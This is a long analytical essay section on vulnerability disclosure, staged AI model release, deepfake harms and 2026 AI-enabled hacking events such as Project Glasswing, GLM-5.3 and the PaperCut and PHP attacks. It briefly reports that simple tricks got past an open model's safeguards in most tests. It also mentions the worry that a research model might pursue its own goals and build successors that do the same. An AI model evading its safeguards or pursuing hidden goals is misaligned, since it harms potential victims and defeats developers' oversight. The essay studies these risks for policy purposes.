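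How quickly organisations fix flaws may depend more on how easy it is to update than on alarm. Cyentia found that organisations fixed half of their Google and Microsoft flaws in about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP's business software. An organisation that would wait 900 days gains very little if the software's maker finishes its patch two months earlier.

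### Firesheep

Releasing a tool can put pressure on many companies at once. On 24 October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser. At the time, many websites encrypted the login page but not the pages that followed. After login, a site recognises a visitor by a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser sends with each request. On an open wireless network, anyone nearby could copy an unencrypted cookie and use it to enter the account. Firesheep copied the cookies automatically and listed the accounts, so a user could open one with a double click. People downloaded it about 100,000 times in roughly a day.

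The weakness was already well known. The security researcher Robert Graham had used it to take over a Gmail account in front of a conference audience in 2007, and in 2009 a group of 38 experts wrote to Google asking it to encrypt its services by default. Encryption also wasn't expensive for a large company. Google said it had needed no extra machines to encrypt all Gmail traffic.

| Service | Users could choose to encrypt everything | Encrypted by default for all users |
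|---|---|---|
| Gmail | July 2008 | January 2010 |
| Facebook | January 2011 | July 2013 |
| Twitter | March 2011 | February 2012 |
| Yahoo Mail | January 2013 | January 2014 |

Firesheep probably led companies to offer encrypted connections sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner. Facebook and Twitter offered the option within five months of Firesheep's release, but Facebook had said in October 2010 that it was already testing encryption and hoped to offer it within months. Microsoft promised the same option for Hotmail in the spring of 2010 and delivered it that November. Facebook also had to deal with a real attack during the Tunisian uprising, when somebody used the country's internet providers to steal Facebook passwords. The company moved Tunisian users to encrypted connections in January 2011, shortly before it offered the option to everyone.

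Gmail was encrypted by default nine months before Firesheep existed, so at least one large company didn't need the tool to prompt it. Yahoo, also on Firesheep's list of sites, took more than two years to offer encryption as an option. It announced encryption by default only in October 2013, after *The Washington Post* reported that the American government was collecting address books from e-mail services. Meanwhile, anyone with a laptop could enter the accounts of people who didn't know they had to change a setting. Facebook users waited up to 33 months from Firesheep's release to be protected by default.

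### Shorter deadlines in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would tell the public about a flaw within about a week of reporting it to the product's maker. The notice names the maker, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change. He recalls that in the early years, makers dismissed such announcements as theoretical. Makers now have more reason to take these notices seriously, because the full details will follow on a known date.

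By November 2026 Project Zero had decided that 90 days was too long to wait before publishing a flaw. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that AI has made it more likely that several people, including attackers, will find the same flaw. AI has also multiplied the number of flaws the team finds, so negotiating with software makers over each one is becoming unmanageable. Project Zero will now publish after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, according to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026). *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

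Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The shorter deadlines apply in 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, likewise attributes them to the greater chance of rediscovery.

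In the earlier calculation, rediscovery raises $p$. Suppose AI increases $p$ from 0.2 to 0.8. A flaw that the maker patches after 60 days then exposes users for an average of 48 days instead of 12, which is worse than the 40 days under immediate publication. If the maker can meet a 30-day deadline, average exposure falls to 24 days. So the case for long secrecy weakens as attackers' tools improve, but a short deadline can still be better than immediate publication.

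However, the calculation stops when the maker releases its patch, and users are not safe until they install it. In June, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 Firefox patches into working attacks in roughly 12 hours, and 8 of 21 Windows patches at a cost of about $2,000 each. If attackers need 16 days to use a patch, the average in the honeypot study, someone who installs it after three weeks is exposed for about five days. If attackers need only hours, that person is exposed for almost the whole three weeks.

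This weakens the old case for publication, because pressure on the maker no longer protects most users before attackers can exploit a flaw. The maker has to publish a patch to protect anyone, but the patch now reveals the flaw to attackers. Silvanovich therefore considers the 30 days of secrecy after a patch no longer meaningful. Faster installation would help most, but publicity has a poor record of achieving that.

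### From flaws to model weights

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), examine whether the lessons of software disclosure apply to AI research by asking what attackers and defenders each gain from a publication. Both sides gain more if they would not otherwise have had the knowledge and can use it. But defenders also need the resources to look for a solution, an effective solution to find, and a way to spread it. With software, defenders usually meet these further conditions, since the maker can write a patch and send it to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the same cannot be assumed for AI, because misuse often exploits people and institutions, which are much harder to change.

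Publishing model weights also puts pressure on the wrong party. When a browser has a flaw, the news names the one company responsible, and that company's engineers can fix it. A model that can break into networks threatens thousands of organisations, but when its weights come out, the news is about the developer, which can't repair other people's computers. A hospital with neglected systems gets no bad publicity until an intruder attacks it. Publishing the weights may frighten the hospital's managers, but it doesn't cause them the embarrassment that Schneier thought made software companies act.

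Firesheep did create that kind of pressure, even though it worked against many targets. It came with a list of about two dozen websites, and anyone could see which were vulnerable. Each company could also fix the problem on its own servers without asking users to install anything. Few uses of a general AI model are so easy to trace to a named company with a known remedy.

A patch also makes the published details of a flaw less valuable to attackers, because fewer machines remain vulnerable as users install it. A model's weights keep much more of their value, because attackers can use the model against weaknesses nobody has fixed yet.

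The meaning of $p$ also changes, from the chance that attackers have already found a flaw to the chance that they already have a model as capable as the one being published. When a developer has just trained a much better model, $p$ may be close to zero for most attackers, so publishing the model would give them a great deal. Once open models have caught up, publishing it gives attackers little, but it also puts little new pressure on defenders.

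The lesson from software applies much better to the flaws that a model finds. Each is in a product whose maker can usually fix it, so the model's developer can keep the weights private, search important software and report each flaw with a deadline. Makers then face the pressure that Schneier wanted, and attackers don't get the model. But the developer decides which software to search, so customers of a small company may wait a long time for anyone to examine its product, whereas with open weights they could examine it themselves. Giving more outside researchers access could reduce this problem, though each additional user makes misuse or a leak more likely.

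Deadlines are harder to carry over to Marks's plan. A fixed release date would put pressure on organisations that delay, but much of the threat would fall on patients and customers, who can't fix an organisation's computers. A regulator could target the pressure better by testing each water company's systems with the withheld model, giving the company the results in private and, after a deadline, naming those that had not fixed the problems. That would put pressure on companies that can afford repairs but keep postponing them. If a company can't afford the repairs, naming it would mainly help attackers find a vulnerable target.

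## The argument that early release builds immunity

Publishing a software flaw puts pressure on the company that has to fix it. The inoculation argument for early release relies on experience instead. It holds that people who have lived with weak AI models will cope better with strong ones, just as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ so that it can later resist the full-strength one. If so, withholding weak models both postpones a defence and leaves people to meet a more dangerous model first, without the mild exposure they would have learned from.

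### OpenAI's case for gradual release

The best-known version of the argument comes from OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI wanted to use the nine months to study the risks as the models grew, and hoped that researchers would find ways to limit misuse and that the public would become a little more sceptical of what it read.

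This plan combined inoculation with withholding by releasing small models while keeping the large one private. OpenAI could also still stop, since, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, malicious use of the August version could have changed the plan for the last one.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports what the company and its partners had learned by the end of its staged release. In a survey by Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the August version, which made OpenAI more willing to publish. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the model's text, which was not accurate enough to rely on alone. Text from larger models was harder to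 detect, but training on it made detectors more accurate. OpenAI gave help with detection as a reason for publishing the weights.

That last finding makes GPT-2 a poor test of inoculation. With so little misuse, society had hardly any harm to learn from, and few organisations had a reason to install a defence. If people adopt defences mainly after they have been harmed, an early model can build immunity only by doing enough damage to make them act, but not so much that they can't recover. A developer would have to judge this before knowing how people will use the model.

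OpenAI later turned the GPT-2 approach into a general policy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing each system, learning from its use and improving the safeguards for the next. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt while the stakes are relatively low. *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, adds the assumption that AI improves steadily, so that developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AI improves in sudden leaps, developers learn much less from weak systems. OpenAI wrote that its caution over GPT-2 reflected its older view that AI would improve in leaps.

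Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had been closely involved in the release, disputed this account (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He replied that nobody's caution had depended on expecting a leap, and that OpenAI had already practised iterative deployment by releasing GPT-2 in steps and sharing the lessons of each. He worried that the new account put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to wait. Both sides can cite the episode as support, because during those nine months the public had early exposure to the small models but not to the largest one.

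OpenAI's statements in 2026 put more weight on preparation. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". But he also writes that society must contend with each new level of capability, that this takes time, and that society will need countermeasures that work against any pathogen. He would have no reason to ask for these if he believed that defence never precedes attack. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* compares such measures to the seat belts that helped make cars broadly beneficial. The comparison isn't very reassuring, since the first American federal rule requiring seat belts in new cars took effect in 1968, sixty years after the Model T went on sale.

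By November 2026, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into several companies and government systems. *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Altman called these incidents lessons and said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. Katz's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (2026) reports that he called for "more caution, not less caution" at the same event. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) adds that the company wants developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This is close to a readiness condition, but it applies to capability and not to the publication of weights.

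Since GPT-2, OpenAI has applied the policy mainly to models it hosts itself. Its 2025 statement says that some models may be released only to trusted users, and that anyone who shares weights should consider how a malicious person could modify them. Some of the learning doesn't require a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests.

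### A warning about sudden jumps

OpenAI emphasises what a developer learns by releasing a model, while *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from AI Futures Notes, focuses on what the public fails to learn when developers hold back. Four months after Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February, the public still couldn't use it. The post argues that if private models keep pulling ahead of public ones, people outside the companies will underestimate AI and have little practice in dealing with it when a much stronger model appears. It therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows down development and its own internal use.

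The AI Futures Notes post is mostly about another danger, that a model doing a company's research might pursue its own goals, or those of a few people, and build successors that do the same. On misuse by outsiders, it concedes that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces that risk in the near term. It considers the effect unclear over roughly one to five years, since public use reveals risks and lets more people work on defences, and considers delay likely to be harmful in the long term. The post also allows that the best protection against misuse may be to keep public models permanently well behind private ones, so that defenders always have the advantage. That would be expensive and require discipline, and if the discipline failed, public capability would jump.

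However, if every model reaches the public a year late, public capability rises as smoothly as it would have without the delay. It jumps only if the gap between unreleased and public models grows and then closes suddenly, for example because somebody steals the weights or a competitor publishes an equally strong model.

For the warning to hold, the jump must also do more damage than the same progress in small steps. Suppose that damage equals the square of each increase in capability, because large increases overwhelm the few people who can respond. Four increases of one unit then do 4 units of damage in total, while a single increase of four units does 16. If damage were proportional to the increase, both paths would do 4. Even in the squared case, defenders who used the delay to halve the effective size of the jump would reduce the damage to 4. The warning is therefore most convincing if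 defenders waste the time they gain.

### Four conditions

Inoculation reduces total harm only under certain conditions:

1. The early version does harm that is small and recoverable.
2. What people learn from it also helps against stronger versions.
3. Defenders respond before the next version circulates.
4. The release doesn't itself bring the stronger version forward.

Altman comes close to stating the requirement that harm be small. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he would accept "bounded risks", including some hacks and scams, in exchange for the benefits of AI, but not catastrophic ones. The reactive defender described earlier also does well only if no single attack is catastrophic.

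Open weights make the harm harder to bound. The oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, which rarely regains its strength and causes outbreaks. A published model can likewise become more dangerous once people modify it. Fine-tuning won't make a small model comparable to Mythos, so the condition can still hold for a model that remains weak after determined people have modified it. The condition is hardest to meet in biology. AI Futures Notes argues that refusals can prevent biological misuse more easily than hacking, because refusing biological requests does little to hinder defenders, but publishing the weights removes this protection.

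A lesson learned from a weak model carries over to stronger ones if it doesn't depend on the weak model's faults. Confirming payments by phone is one such lesson. But someone who learned to recognise fake pictures by their mangled hands may trust a better model's fake because its hands look right. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time, but he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from their predecessors. Open weights can help because researchers can examine a published model's inner workings and study how it fails.

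But frequent releases leave less time to respond to each one. Suppose a new level of capability circulates every four months and an organisation needs nine months to adapt to each, one at a time. After three years, nine levels have circulated and the organisation has adapted to four. Smaller steps would help only if each took less work to adapt to. A company that hosts its model can slow its releases when it sees defenders falling behind. With open weights, the pace depends on whichever developer publishes next, and the earlier models stay in use.

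The biggest downside of release may be that it speeds up AI progress, according to AI Futures Notes. Other developers can use a public model to automate their research, or train their own models on its output. Anthropic has begun trying to block such uses, which the developer of an open model can't do. The effect depends on who publishes. An open model several months behind the frontier does little for the leading companies, which already have something better, but it helps the developers behind them, who are the most likely to publish the next open model.

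### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have studied the related question of how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and if it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

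Let $\mu$ be society's estimate of the chance that a disaster will ever come. If one is coming, it arrives at an average rate $\lambda$, so each year without a disaster makes the estimate more optimistic:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu).$$

For instance, if $\mu$ starts at 20% and $\lambda$ is 0.1 a year, ten quiet years reduce the estimate to about 8%. The equation doesn't include the number of sectors using the technology. People learn just as fast if nobody adopts it, so waiting gives them information without exposing them to the harm. A sector should switch only when

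$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}-\frac{(\alpha-\delta)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the qualities of the new and old technologies and $\alpha$ is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, which is the product of the expected rate of disaster $\mu\lambda$, the chance $\eta$ of being unable to switch back, and the lasting loss from being stuck. The lasting loss depends on the damage $\delta$, the growth rates $g_N$ and $g_O$, and the rate $\rho$ at which people discount the future.

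Adoption should start slowly and usually speed up later, once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. When the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because the damage from misuse grows with its abilities and a short delay gives up little compared with the large benefits still to come. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast because they ignore part of the harm to others.

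Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed the assumption about learning. In this model there are two periods, and society adopts the technology at a rate $x$ between 0 and 1 in the first. If the technology is harmful, the harm comes to light by the second period with probability $x$. After a first period without bad news, the estimate of the chance of harm falls to

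$$\tilde\mu=\frac{\mu(1-x)}{\mu(1-x)+1-\mu}.$$

If nobody uses the technology, $x$ is zero and nobody learns anything. Gans represents Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption by replacing $x$ with a fixed number, so that people discover the harm at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning".

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on this choice. In each period, a fully released model brings a gain of 10 if it is harmless and a loss of 45 if it is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 20%. Release therefore loses 1 per period on average, so nobody would release the model without the prospect of learning whether it is harmful. Suppose that there is no discounting and that this becomes known by the second period, either because people used the model in the first or because time passed.

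| What reveals the harm | Can the developer withdraw the model? | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes | +7 | 0 |
| Use | No | −2 | 0 |
| Time | Yes | +7 | +8 |
| Time | No | −2 | +8 |

In the first row, an early release loses 1 on average and then, with 80% probability, the model proves harmless and earns 10 in the second period. Waiting earns nothing, because people learn nothing in the meantime. In the third row, waiting provides the same information without the early loss. The best decision changes from releasing to waiting only because the information comes from a different source.

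A full release of open weights corresponds to the two rows where the developer can't withdraw the model, and waiting is better in both. But Gans also allows partial adoption. If the developer can limit the first release to half of users, it has an even chance of discovering the harm while only those users are committed. This earns an average of 0.75, slightly better than never releasing. A public download doesn't allow such a trial, because one user can copy the weights for everyone else. Learning from use is also worthwhile only if the initial harm is small enough. If the loss were 100 instead of 45, even a full release that the developer could withdraw would lose 4 on average.

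Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for direct effects but can miss what happens when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. The DNA screening test is an example of testing for a direct effect, and the British banks' surprise at where card thieves went next shows how a change in behaviour can be missed. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but acknowledge that early adoption may teach people more, or increase the risk.

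Gans adds support for the demand-pull account by pointing out that harms seen in real use are clearly real, which motivates regulators to respond strongly. But in Gans's model, when people learn from use and can reverse adoption, reducing the potential damage in advance also reduces the value of learning early, so a better-prepared society gains less from early exposure.

Society also learns very little from how people use a model if nobody sees that use. When people misuse a downloaded model, others may learn about it only from the victims. With a hosted release, the developer can monitor use and withdraw access, so society gets much of the learning that Gans describes and the release can still be stopped. Hosted release reveals less about what attackers can do once they modify a model freely, and researchers would have to test that separately.

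*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning from both use and the passage of time. It considers a company that decides how far to scale up a technology, can never scale it back, and usually knows more than the regulator about the technology's dangers. The paper shows that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how much the company may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as news arrives. The regulator doesn't need to know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. Slower scaling also gives people time to build defences. A regulator could apply such a cap to a hosted model by letting the developer add users gradually. Publishing a model's weights takes it from no outside users to any number at once, so the cap would have to apply to which models developers publish.

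### Deepfakes and cloned voices

Deepfakes are a useful test because weak tools came years before strong ones. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, and free software soon let others make their own. The harm was documented almost immediately. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. That year, in the first widely reported voice fraud, criminals apparently imitated a chief executive and got a British energy company to transfer €220,000.

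Much better tools followed in 2022 and 2023. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, which left no time to prepare. In January 2023 ElevenLabs opened a service that could clone a voice from a short recording, and reported misuse within about a week.

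| Technology | Wider circulation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped video | From late 2017 | Reddit ban in February 2018; Virginia law in July 2019 |
| AI image generators with open weights | From 2022 | US federal law in May 2025; removal duty from May 2026 |
| Cheap voice cloning | From January 2023 | ElevenLabs soon restricted access; US ruling on robocalls in February 2024 |

The fastest responses came from organisations that could act alone or already had a suitable rule. Reddit banned the videos within a few months. After calls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached voters in New Hampshire in January 2024, the American communications regulator took 18 days to declare that an existing law on automated calls covered AI voices.

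Congress took much longer to act. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It gave online platforms until 19 May 2026, about eight and a half years after the first deepfakes, to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. One case that prompted the law involved a Texas schoolgirl whose classmate made fake nude pictures of her in 2023. This history fits the demand-pull account, but it also shows how much harm can accumulate before demand produces a law.

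Recent figures suggest that the harm has grown faster than the defences. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Better searching may explain part of this 260-fold increase, but is very unlikely to explain all of it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful barrier to copying someone's voice without consent. All these figures predate the deadline for platforms, so they can't show whether the removal duty works.

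xAI restricted Grok's image feature within weeks under public pressure, but nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have downloaded and fine-tuned to make pornography.

Judged by the four conditions, the early exposure brought some immunity, but late. Society as a whole could absorb the harm, but most victims of the first deepfakes were individual women, and many of them could not undo it. Some lessons have lasted. A law against fake intimate images and the habit of confirming payments by phone both apply however realistic fakes become. Detectors have held up much less well, performing poorly on newer fakes. Congress didn't respond before stronger tools arrived, and public code and weights helped people build them.

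The record doesn't show that withholding would have worked better. Legislators had almost five years between the first face-swapped videos and Stable Diffusion, and they passed no federal law against such images despite real victims and wide publicity. Another year without open image generators might have spared some people without making Congress act any sooner. But this history is a poor precedent for relying on exposure to prepare society for more dangerous models, since a government that takes eight years to respond to a visible harm will fall far behind capabilities that reach open models within months.

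## What defenders did in 2026 before comparable open models arrived

Nobody held back the early deepfake tools for long, so we can learn little from their history about what defenders do while a dangerous capability is still private. The hacking models of 2026 are the closest thing to a test. On 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws and build complete attacks from them without human help, and gave the model only to selected defenders. The first open model of roughly similar ability, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, came out in late August. For almost five months, defenders knew about the capability and some could use it, but nobody could download a comparable model.

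| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to partners in Project Glasswing |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, a weaker model |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back its weights for two weeks |
| 31 August | An attacker uses AI agents to break into hundreds of print servers |
| September onwards | Britain's cyber security agency sees a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks |
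| 21 October | The maintainers of the programming language PHP release emergency fixes |

The strong form of the objection implies that defenders achieved nothing before late August, while the weak form implies only that they achieved much less per month before then than after.

### Repairs under Project Glasswing

Anthropic's partners were about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, including Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from 22 May, reported that the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, of which 400 were serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found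 two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Mozilla's repairs refute the strong form of the objection. The company finished them at least three months before anyone could download a comparable model, and it did not need an attacker to reveal the flaws. It had seen the capability demonstrated, had private access to the model, and had engineers who could change the code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, but the browser still has others, so these repairs were only part of the defence.

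Progress was slower in open-source software, which companies build into their products but volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 of these projects.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
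| Patched | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to receive them straight away.

Anthropic gives three reasons why it had counted only 75 patches for 530 reports, or 14%, a figure that at first looks like good evidence for the objection. Many maintainers were still early in the 90 days that Anthropic allowed them before publication. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had missed their patches. The reports were also adding to the backlog of overworked maintainers. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this presumably covers only flaws already patched, so the average would rise as maintainers finished the harder ones.

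Most of the suspected flaws had not reached a maintainer. People had yet to check about 4,450 of them, and Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws waiting to be reported. This part of the delay happened because there were too few people to check, report and repair so many flaws, not because defenders were complacent about attacks.

Repairs went faster where a company owned the code and employed the programmers. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool based on Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. That total seems to include minor flaws, so it isn't directly comparable with the 75.

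Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, observed that "almost none" of the flaws had patches, thought there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details while the flaws remain unpatched, and it promised to publish more once users had installed the patches. Until then, outsiders have to rely on totals from a company that benefits if its model looks powerful. The Firefox figure is more reliable because Mozilla made those repairs.

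Later figures are harder to interpret. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) still cited Anthropic's count of 10,000 flaws found, which gives little indication of how many remained unfixed. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in October alone. GLM-5.3 was public by then, so those patches can't all be credited to the withheld model.

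### Paying for defence before an attack

Organisations outside Project Glasswing had been warned but did not have access to the model. Before GLM-5.2 came out, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told them to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates they would have to install quickly, The Record reported.

In *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, Alspach (2026) quotes Kathryn Hall of the security firm Optiv as saying that "boardrooms are now listening" to requests that security staff had struggled to get onto the agenda. Jason Lewkowicz of the consulting firm Accenture said that about 80% of worried clients at first wanted only to install patches faster, but that by October about 80% wanted to rethink their whole approach. According to Gary Brickhouse of GuidePoint Security, companies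 had planned to move gradually to continuous checks for ways attackers could get into their systems, and Mythos made them do it sooner.

All three work for firms that profit when boards are worried, and they spoke in October, after GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month. But Alspach dates the first mobilisation to the April announcement, and IBM's May survey of breached organisations supports this. So a credible demonstration seems able to create demand for defence without an attack. That demand varies, and Hall found that progress also differed greatly between organisations.

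Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) adds a reason to think that money mattered as much as the model. Twenty-one large organisations recorded serious flaws at 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Mythos may have been much better at finding flaws, but defenders were also suddenly spending far more on looking for them. Anthropic alone was providing up to $100 million in credits for its models, and OpenAI had a similar programme.

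Earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The security startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clear advantage was in turning flaws into working attacks, where Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend.

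If defenders could have found many of these flaws earlier with models on general sale, most of them apparently didn't try hard enough, which supports the incentive premise for 2025. But weaker models had circulated throughout that year without prompting such a search. Defenders began one when Anthropic announced a stronger model, paid for its use, and warned that attackers would soon have something similar. The stronger model's weights were private at the time.

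Because Mythos was particularly good at producing working attacks, publishing it in April would have helped attackers with their hardest step more than it would have helped defenders with theirs, which was repair. An attacker can't break in without a working attack, whereas defenders use one mainly to confirm that a flaw is real and to decide which flaws to fix first.

### The arrival of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

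GLM-5.2 alarmed security researchers even though it only matched closed models from about four months earlier and so did not put Mythos's abilities into circulation. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, and it cost about half as much to run. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the safety organisation SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the same test.

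Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. For this model too, a staged release gave chosen security partners a short time to prepare. According to Axios, Z.ai also announced that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

The company presented the release as a challenge to the restrictions on Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies should not control them. Small teams outside Project Glasswing did need help, though overworked maintainers needed help with repairs more than they needed another scanner.

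Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, could build complete attacks by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests but never worked on Anthropic's protected models. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people could do, but accepted that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but Barry also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models for hacking.

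### PaperCut and PHP

The first large attack of the autumn did not depend on GLM-5.3. On 27 August PaperCut, which makes print-management software for offices and schools, issued emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already using. Another campaign against the same flaws began four days later, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, found that the attacker practised on a private copy of the software before using hundreds of AI agents against real organisations. The agents used a model from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models, and ran in Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents. They broke into at least 440 servers in 48 countries, and GreyNoise could name 395 of the victims. In at least 12 cases, the attacker quickly gained administrator control of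 the victim's wider network.

Withholding Mythos could not have prevented this campaign, because the attacker used another developer's model and flaws that were already public. The organisations needed to install a patch within four days, and many didn't. Ticong (2026) reports in *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* that educational organisations owned 204 of the servers. Schools and universities often have few security staff, so another announcement about AI would probably have made little difference to how fast they installed the patch.

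The PHP emergency in October was a more complicated case. PHP runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites, and two critical flaws in it could let an attacker take control of a server. According to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), several researchers used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a flaw that had been in the code for 14 years. Someone had noticed it in 2024, but nobody had thought it significant.

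The maintainers prepared patches privately and announced that they would publish them on 21 October. Dan Lorenc, whose team was helping to test them, released patched versions of the software more than six hours early, which gave attackers a chance to study the fix before most sites could install it. Lorenc's team had found the same flaw independently a few days before, by giving a leading model little more than an instruction to look for bad flaws in PHP. Amazon had seen attacks as early as 17 October.

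Many site owners took precautions. The message board 4chan stopped accepting posts, and several other sites shut down until they could update. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, soon came under attack. Its staff used Claude to write patches for the older versions of PHP they were still running, then tested the patches with simulated attacks by AI models on their own machines. They had the site back online within about a day.

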